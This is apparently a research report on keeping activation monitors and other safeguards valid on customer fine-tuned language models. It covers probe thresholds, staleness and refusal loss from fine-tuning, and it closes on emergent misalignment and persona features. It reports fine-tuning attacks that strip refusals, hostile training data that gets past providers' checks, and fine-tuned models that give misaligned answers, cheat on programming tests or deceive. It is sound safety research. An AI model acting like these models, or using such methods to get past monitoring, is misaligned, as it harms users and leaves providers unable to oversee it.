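# Keeping activation monitors and other safeguards valid on customer fine-tuned models

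## What fine-tuning changes and what an activation monitor reads

Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts an existing AI model to a narrower purpose. A law firm might want a model that knows its terminology, or a retailer one that answers in the tone of its help desk. Several companies that sell access to large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, and the company, called the provider, trains its own model on them and runs the result for that customer. The model as the provider released and tested it is the base model, and the version trained on a customer's data is a customer fine-tune. Customer fine-tunes are one kind of derived model, which is any model made by training another model further.

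Providers test the safeguards around their models before release, but they run those tests on the base model. The results may not hold for a version that a customer has fine-tuned. This is a particular concern for activation monitors, which use the numbers a model computes internally, because fine-tuning changes those numbers.

### From uploaded data to a private model

The customer starts with a file of examples, one per line, each usually a short conversation ending in the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50; Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and a training method, and submits the job. Training runs on the provider's machines and takes minutes to hours, according to Microsoft's *Customize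 a model with fine-tuning*. The provider then gives the new model its own identifier, which the customer uses in each request in place of the base model's name. At Microsoft, the identifier is the base model's name followed by "ft" and a job number.

One fine-tuning job can produce more than one usable model. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a complete working copy of the model, after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three. Microsoft also lets customers further train OpenAI models they have already fine-tuned, so a model can be several rounds of fine-tuning removed from its base model.

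The services offer three main kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on inputs paired with the outputs the customer wants. Preference fine-tuning, which Microsoft offers as direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it on comparisons between better and worse responses. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well.

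OpenAI is winding down fine-tuning on its own platform, but other companies still offer it. OpenAI closed its self-serve platform to new users in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which will happen on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI models through its own cloud, including, by invitation, reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5. Google's fine-tuning instructions use Gemini 3.5 Flash as their example, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* covers Amazon's Nova models. Tinker, a service from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, opened in 2025 with 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and has since added more than 20, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). Most of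 those models come from other companies, so the company running the service usually isn't the one that made the base model.

### Low-rank adapters

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. Many services instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

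W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, can be very small. In GPT-3, for example, W can be a square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, which holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. Training starts with B set to zero, so at the first step W' equals W and the customer's model is an exact copy of the base model. All later differences between the two models are in BA, the adapter.

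Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, against 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. LoRA also reduces the computation needed to serve many customers. For an input x, the adapted layer computes W'x = Wx + BAx, and the expensive term, Wx, uses the same W for every customer. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a serving system that computes Wx for many customers' requests in one batch, adds each customer's small BAx separately, and keeps idle adapters in ordinary memory until a request needs them. The system served thousands of adapters on a single graphics processor or across several. *MinT* (2026) describes a system whose catalogue was tested with a million adapter versions.

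Microsoft says it fine-tunes with LoRA. Customers of Google's service choose an "adapter size", which influences how many parameters the training can change.

A small adapter can have a large effect on a model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets when the rank was high enough for the data, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. LoRA also worked better with adapters in all of a model's layers than with the original recipe, which modified only the attention matrices (the part of each layer that moves information between words). A provider that puts adapters in all layers changes the computation at every depth, including wherever a monitor is attached.

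### Activations, probes and alarm thresholds

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. We call the list for one token at one layer h. The numbers in h are unlabeled and have no obvious meaning to a person, but much of the information the model has computed about the text can be recovered from them, often with very simple methods.

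The usual method is a linear probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, a study from OpenAI, describe it as logistic regression on the activations of one layer:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of the same length as h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies w and h entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a sum of 0 becomes 0.5 and a sum of 2 becomes about 0.88. To fit the probe, researchers take passages that people have labelled as, say, harassment or not, run them through the model, record h, and use a standard algorithm to find the w and b that best separate the two groups. The resulting w is a direction among the activations of that particular model.

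A thousand-token exchange produces a thousand values of h, and the designer has to decide how to combine them. Tillman and Mossing tried using only the last token and, separately, taking the maximum over all tokens.

Probes are attractive mainly because they add almost no computation. The model already computes h while producing its answer, whereas asking a language model to judge the text requires extra passes through the network. However, probes need labelled data. Tillman and Mossing, working with a ChatGPT-4o snapshot, found that asking the model was a reasonable baseline where computing power was plentiful, and that probes could beat it substantially given enough training examples. An activation monitor is a probe or similar reader that a provider runs on live traffic to flag or block exchanges. Google and Anthropic have both built probes for this purpose.

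The provider has to choose a threshold score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Raising the threshold can cause the monitor to miss more harmful exchanges, while lowering it can cause more false alarms. Suppose a probe scores five harmful exchanges at 0.97, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, and ten harmless ones at 0.88, 0.70, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15.

| Alarm threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms |
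|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.55 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The middle row shows recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful examples caught when the threshold allows only a set share of harmless ones to be flagged. Here, recall is 80% at a 10% false-positive rate. The other common measure, AUC (also written AUROC), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. In this example, the harmful one scores higher in 46 of the 50 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

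A monitor with a high AUC can still miss most deceptive cases when false alarms are kept rare. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes to detect misleading reports by AI agents that carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. One probe had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% false-positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. Even at 1%, a service that handles a million harmless exchanges a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily, so a provider may well want a lower rate. Recall at a low false-positive rate is therefore more informative than AUC for judging a monitor in deployment, and AUC is best treated as a first screen.

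### Three safeguards and their dependence on the weights

A provider may vouch for several protections at once, and fine-tuning affects them differently.

The model learns during training to refuse requests such as those for help with a crime. That learned behaviour is stored entirely in the weights, and a customer's training job either changes the weights or adds an adapter to them, which has the same effect.

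A text classifier is a separate model that scores the main model's input and output text. The customer's fine-tuning doesn't change the classifier, so it gives the same text the same score as before. Fine-tuning can still affect its accuracy indirectly, because the fine-tuned model may write in a specialised format or vocabulary that the classifier was never tested on. The old error rates are then weak evidence of how well the classifier handles the new text.

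An activation monitor falls between the two. The provider stores w and b outside the model and can leave them unchanged, but the activations now come from the customer's version. They are h + Δh, where h is the original model's activations and Δh is the change that fine-tuning makes on the same text. The sum inside the sigmoid therefore changes from w·h + b to w·h + w·Δh + b. The added term, w·Δh, depends on the direction of Δh as well as its size. A large Δh at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, but a small one along w can move many exchanges across the threshold, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning prevents Δh from pointing that way.

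Some probes don't have this dependence. Zhang and colleagues recorded what various commercial agents wrote and did, replayed the transcripts through a separate open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. A provider could do the same with a customer's traffic. This report counts such a probe as a text classifier, because it uses only the text from the customer's model and again requires running a second model.

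A classifier and an activation monitor are worth running together. The 2024 paper *Activation Monitoring* found that probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and held up better under deliberate attack, and that the two made uncorrelated errors. If each independently misses 20% of harmful exchanges, together they miss only 4%. But if the probe's miss rate rises to 50% on a customer's model, together they miss 10%, and the increase will go unnoticed unless someone measures it.

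Fine-tuning can also weaken overall protection by reducing refusals, even if the monitor's measured recall stays the same. If a base model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and a monitor catches 80% of the rest, one harmful answer gets through. If fine-tuning cuts refusals to 50 and the monitor still catches 80% of the rest, ten get through.

### What a monitoring guarantee claims

A monitoring guarantee, as used here, is a claim that a monitor catches a stated share of a stated harm, at a stated false-alarm rate, on stated traffic, for a stated model. For example, a provider might claim that a probe catches 80% of requests for help with writing malware, at a 1% false-alarm rate, on English-language chat, for one named version of a base model. Leaving out any part makes the claim too vague to check. Tillman and Mossing, for instance, tested separately how probes carried over between English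 and other languages and between chat and other text, because success on one kind of traffic does not establish success on another.

An activation monitor's guarantee rests on evidence from the base model, and fine-tuning replaces that model with one for which there is no evidence yet. Fine-tuning often changes the traffic too, since a customer who trains a model for insurance claims will mostly send it insurance claims.

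The claim is therefore untested, though it may still be true. If w·Δh is close to zero for the harm in question, a frozen probe (the old probe, used unchanged) performs as it did before. If w·Δh is large, the probe may lose accuracy. Researchers have measured this loss, called staleness, on fine-tuned models. Until a provider measures it on the model in question, it has no grounds to quote the old accuracy figure or to declare the monitor broken.

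Routine operating statistics may not reveal a problem either. If fine-tuning lowers each of the fifteen scores above by 0.12 and the threshold stays at 0.75, the ranking does not change, so the AUC is still 0.92. One harmless exchange in ten still sets off an alarm, because its score drops only from 0.88 to 0.76. But recall halves, from four in five to two in five, and a provider that watched only its false-alarm rate would miss this drop. Lowering the threshold to 0.63 restores the original performance in this case, but the provider needs labelled harmful examples from the new model to find that out. If the harmful and harmless scores had moved by different amounts, the ranking could have changed, and there might have been no threshold that restored the old performance.

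Revalidation means measuring a safeguard again on the changed model before relying on it. Revalidating one model takes moderate effort. By the usual statistical formula, estimating a recall of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 harmful examples, and estimating a false-positive rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 harmless ones. Tillman and Mossing used a harassment test set, labelled by hand by experts, with 149 positive and 373 negative passages. That is enough to estimate an 80% recall to within roughly six points, but too few to estimate a 1% false-positive rate with much precision. A provider would need such a set for each harm it makes a claim about, with harmless examples that resemble the customer's own traffic. It would also have to run the set on every customer fine-tune it serves, and with LoRA there can be thousands of these on one machine.

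## Safety behaviour lost through commercial fine-tuning services

A customer's training job can directly weaken a model's refusals. Researchers showed in 2023 that this takes little training. OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT.

### The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, using Meta's official recipe. They tested each model before and after training on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories of use that the companies' policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5, so it leaves out replies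 that gave only partial help.

The researchers used three kinds of training data. The explicitly harmful data paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The implicitly harmful data consisted of ten examples with no toxic content that trained the model to put obedience first. The harmless data came from three public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct adds images.

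| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful, 10 examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Explicitly harmful, 100 examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Implicitly harmful, 10 examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
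| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. None of the test requests appeared in the harmful training data, so the loss of safety behaviour extended beyond the examples used in training. The starting rates differ between rows because the researchers used a different system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) with each dataset. They kept the prompt the same before and after training, so the two rates in each row can be compared.

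The harmless datasets did less damage, but they probably resemble most of what customers upload. Refusals weakened after a single pass through the data in all five combinations of model and harmless dataset. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worse-affected categories. Larger updates and smaller batches generally did more damage to Llama, but extra passes through the data did not necessarily add to it.

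Weaker refusals also leave more harmful replies for a monitor to catch. Even if a monitor caught 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful replies both before and after Alpaca training, the share of these test requests that drew an undetected harmful reply would rise from 1.1% to 6.4%.

### Why harmless training erodes refusals

Supervised fine-tuning searches for a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises this sum over the customer's examples:

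Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the original weights, sᵢ the system prompt, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the answer the customer wants. The model assigns that answer a probability p, and −log p shrinks as p rises, from 0.69 when p is 0.5 to 0.11 when p is 0.9. The sum includes only terms for the customer's own answers, so if the file contains no harmful requests, a model that has stopped refusing them can score just as well as one that still refuses.

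Qi and colleagues tried to preserve safety by mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% without these examples, 19.7% with 500 of them, and 22.1% with 1,000. The last figure is still four times the original 5.5%. The refusal examples helped, but they did not replace the much longer safety training the model received before release.

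The missing safety term explains why training can erode refusals without penalty, but not why training on recipes and essay questions makes a model more likely to help with fraud. Part of the reason is how far the answers in the customer's data differ from those the model would write itself. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had the small open model Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on those. The objective still had no safety term, yet the model became only slightly more harmful, and far less so than when it trained on the datasets' original answers.

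Another part of the answer may be that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of harmful test requests. They then took versions of Llama 2 and Gemma without safety training and started each reply with a stock refusal phrase. Llama's harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model that has learned only from ordinary text tends to continue a refusal once one has begun. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing the opening words, which is where models with and without safety training differed most.

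If a model's safety behaviour depends mainly on the first few tokens of its response, a few weight updates could remove much of it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. A modified training objective that kept those probabilities close to their original values reduced the damage, which is stronger evidence for the role of these tokens than the timing alone. However, this step-by-step experiment used harmful data, and the explanation was extended to harmless data only by analogy.

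### Later tests of the explanation

Two studies from late 2026 directly tested fine-tuning on harmless data, both using open models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase, with no change to the weights, cut that share by about half, so the opening words clearly matter but don't account for all of the unsafe answers.

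Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to changes late in the network. They measured sharpness, which is roughly how strongly a small change to the weights can alter the probability of a given answer. After fine-tuning, sharpness in one of the final layer's weight matrices had risen 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions in a comparison model. Accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%. The refusal signal still built up through the layers, but the compliance signal was now stronger. When the researchers copied activations between the original and fine-tuned models, the final layer had the most influence on which signal was stronger.

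They also tested a rival explanation, that a few unusual training examples do most of the harm because they conflict with the weights that support refusal. Random examples, the most conflicting examples and the least conflicting ones all weakened refusals to a similar degree, so a customer could not rely on removing the unusual examples to make a training file safe.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used probes to test whether fine-tuned models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or still had it but no longer acted on it. They fitted the probes on eight open chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points in 84 of these versions.

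At the last token of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before. Their AUC was at least 0.9987 on every fine-tune, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the model produces the first word of its reply, the gap between scores for harmful and harmless requests, measured relative to their spread, had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the 84 weakened models. The median was 87% in the other 54.

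This fits the first-words explanation well, since the change occurs where the model selects its first word. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the change causes the loss of refusals, so the link remains a correlation. The near-perfect results at the end of the request are also partly due to the test material, whose harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, the weakened models kept a median of 84% of the original separation.

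A monitor's miss rate depends heavily on where its probe reads activations. With the original alarm threshold, the probe at the end of the request missed at most 3% of harmful requests in the weakened models, while the probe just before the reply missed a median of 39%.

A published fine-tuning attack gets past defences that protect only the start of a reply. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) reproduced it on a hosted OpenAI model in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. Safety training can affect more than the opening words, however. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a different training order that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. The resulting models better resisted attacks that supply the opening of a reply, but this doesn't show that they would still refuse harmful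 requests after a customer fine-tuned them.

### Which customers are most at risk

A customer cannot tell how much a harmless-looking file will weaken refusals, but the type of data gives some indication. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, broad collections of instructions weakened refusals most. Low-rank adapters trained on Alpaca weakened them by at least ten points in all 21 fine-tunes of the seven main models, with a median of 22 points. Adapters trained on Dolly reached the ten-point threshold in 18 of 21 fine-tunes, and those trained on a set of coding instructions did so in 15. Medical exam questions never had an effect that large, and grade-school maths problems did in only one model, OLMo-2-13B. On this evidence, a company training a general assistant runs a greater risk than one training a narrow question-answering tool.

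The evidence on narrow tasks conflicts, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the maths dataset GSM8K, but Cao and colleagues found no such loss in the same Llama model trained on the same data. Differences in training settings or safety tests could explain this, but a provider would be unwise to rely on one study to exempt maths tutors from testing.

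The results for general instructions are more consistent. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that training on Dolly made Llama-3.1-8B and two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, substantially more harmful.

Low-rank adapters seem to reduce the effect but not eliminate it. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, compared with 34% to 59% after adapter training on the three instruction datasets and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also found that adapters limited the early damage, but that this protection weakened as training data increased.

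Chance also affects how much safety behaviour a model loses. When Cao and colleagues repeated a training run with a different random seed, which changes only arbitrary details such as the order of examples, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs weakened refusals by ten points and others did not. Fraser and colleagues found that one configuration of Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the run. A provider that tests one fine-tune therefore learns little about the next one, even if the same customer retrains on the same file.

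### Newer models on commercial services

Most of these results come from open models, which researchers can train and inspect freely. A commercial service may add protections that outsiders cannot see, and there are signs that OpenAI did so after 2023. Qi and colleagues reported their results to the company before publishing them.

In 2025, Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In repeated tests, the fine-tuned models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original, while the open models in the same study became substantially less safe. OpenAI's training log showed that the company had run a safety evaluation on the fine-tuned model. Partway through the tests, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of the benchmark's questions on political persuasion.

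This result is good news for ordinary customers, though it covers only one small model and two datasets. The fine-tuned weights could have kept their refusals, or OpenAI could have filtered the replies of a model whose refusals had weakened. Fraser and colleagues could not tell which from outside, and how much a monitor needs to catch depends on the answer.

Deliberate attacks continued to work on newer models. Later studies, including *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), got harmful training past providers' screening of uploaded data. Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to make eight hostile and five harmless fine-tunes from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. All eight hostile models passed OpenAI's existing checks, and the researchers confirmed that each gave harmful answers.

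GPT-4.1 is the newest hosted model in these studies, well behind the models that companies sell today. The studies did not test the newer models on Microsoft's and Google's services. By the time OpenAI's fine-tuning platform began to close, it offered only versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised training and o4-mini for reinforcement training, according to a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. Researchers can no longer repeat the original experiment either, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models.

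### The ordinary customer and the hostile customer

Qi and colleagues give the example of a customer who fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high-school students. The customer trusts the provider's safety training and doesn't think to test for harmful answers. If fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, the students may be the first to find out. This customer isn't trying to hide anything and would presumably welcome a warning or a repaired model. A simple comparison of refusal rates before and after fine-tuning can reveal the problem.

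A hostile customer wants a model that answers harmful requests. Qi and colleagues assumed that this customer could choose only the training data, while the provider controlled the training and kept the weights, and found that choosing the data was enough to remove most refusals. A hostile customer can also choose data so that the damage does not show in ordinary tests. Egler and colleagues made several hostile fine-tunes that looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful requests and gave harmful answers only to someone who knew how to ask. In other fine-tunes, training on a narrow kind of bad data changed the model's behaviour far beyond its refusals, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

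The provider sees only the data and the resulting model, which makes the customer's intent hard to judge. Egler and colleagues built an AI agent to examine fine-tuning jobs and score their risk, and it often gave high scores to harmless ones. Some of those scores were reasonable. A model trained on Kashmiri text, for instance, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were neither very helpful nor very coherent. Banning that customer would be unfair, but serving the model without further protection would be a mistake. A provider needs to respond to weakened refusals whatever it decides about the customer.

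All the misuse described here took place in research, and none of these sources documents a real customer who removed a hosted model's refusals and then used the model to cause harm. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because the provider is best placed to notice it and may not publish what it finds.

Regulators often treat closed models, whose weights stay with the company, as safer than open ones. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), written by several of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments, argues from those results that a fine-tuning service brings the risks of the two much closer together. It recommends that policymakers concentrate on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks. The argument is strong for refusals alone, because ten examples were enough to remove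 most of them from both the closed model and the open one. But a company that hosts the fine-tuned model can still monitor its traffic and shut it off, and it loses both options once someone has downloaded the weights.

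## Broad misalignment from narrow training data, and the internal features that track it

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and it can also lead a model to give harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) described how training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The paper's title has become the usual name for this effect.

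### Insecure code and its control conditions

Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with a Python task and the answer contained code with a security flaw. The user had not asked for insecure code, and the answer did not mention the flaw.

*Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

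As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because they drew interesting behaviour. The rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%, which is the fairer estimate, although neither set resembles a real customer's traffic.

Two control conditions helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to coding tasks did not become misaligned, so neither fine-tuning in general nor programming as a subject explains the effect. In the other control, the answers still contained insecure code, but the users said they wanted it for educational purposes. The original study found no broad misalignment there either, which suggested that the misalignment came from the assistant's apparent bad faith and not from the insecure code itself. This control now looks less conclusive,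 because *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples did become misaligned on questions that included cues from the training prompts.

Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak. A model can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes. A provider that compares only refusal rates before and after fine-tuning could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

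### How widely the effect occurs

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it much less consistently in open models. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, repeated the training with a second random seed, and counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard with both seeds. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in four large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

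Smaller models are also vulnerable, because other kinds of data affect them more. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on dangerous advice about extreme sports. After training, between 7.4% and 26.4% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. Training the same models on sensible answers to the same sports questions resulted in a rate of at most 0.46%.

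In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They trained GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in any field caused broad misalignment, while correct ones did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, a model suggested bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for a provider to spot when inspecting customers' data.

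Wang and colleagues got similar results with reinforcement learning, using graders that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. But human-written data containing mistakes produced almost no misalignment as long as the fine-tuned model remained coherent. Most of the strong results come from deliberately wrong answers written by a language model, so they give little evidence of how often an ordinary customer would run into the problem.

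Training settings also affect how misaligned a model becomes. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had already learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming misaligned. They could not get such checkpoints for GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A careful customer could use an earlier checkpoint or lower the learning rate, but a hostile customer has no reason to do either.

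### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Mixing harmless examples into the training data can hide a model's misalignment on standard questions without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers to the same questions in a code-like format, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

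Repairing a model with further training can also leave misalignment that standard questions don't reveal. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on a few hundred correct examples, which almost eliminated misaligned answers on their test. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but their models still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues. Good results on standard questions are therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on prompts that resemble its training data, which may be most of what the customer sends it.

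### Features before and after fine-tuning

Behavioural tests reveal only the behaviour their questions elicit, so Wang and colleagues also examined the models' activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call each direction a feature, and many correspond to a concept people can name, such as sarcasm.

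The autoencoder had 2.1 million features and read GPT-4o's middle layer. Wang and colleagues ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the change in each feature's average activation:

change = (average after fine-tuning) − (average before)

They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most and tested whether each one affected behaviour. They added a multiple of the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations and checked whether its answers became misaligned. They also subtracted a multiple of the direction from the activations of misaligned models and checked whether their answers improved. Ten features had the strongest effects in both tests.

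The strongest of the ten features responded to text in which morally dubious characters speak, and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in its original training, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad character because that makes those answers more probable. They think this character then affects the model's answers on every other subject. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a compatible explanation for this spread. They found that a generally misaligned model is more stable and fits the training data better than one that misbehaves only on the narrow task.

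The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every sound one across the fine-tuning datasets that Wang and colleagues examined. However, they chose the feature partly because it had risen in nine of those misaligned models, so the test was not independent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the idea generalises, with the same kind of comparison in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Directly strengthening a single feature caused a sound model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

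The toxic persona feature also rose in some models that passed the behavioural test. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones. With 5% bad examples, the feature had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In another experiment, a GPT-4o model that learned to cheat on programming tests also scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature was more active in it than in a comparison model, and it was more deceptive on other tests.

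The 5% result compares models trained on different mixtures, so it does not show that the feature changes before behaviour does during a single training run, although the researchers call it an early warning. The 0% score may also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. Wang and colleagues' models with 5% bad data may likewise have been misaligned on prompts that the 44 questions did not cover.

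The experiment is also mildly encouraging for frozen probes, because the directions the autoencoder had learned from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text remained useful after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues caution that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require other tools.

### Persona vectors and an independent test

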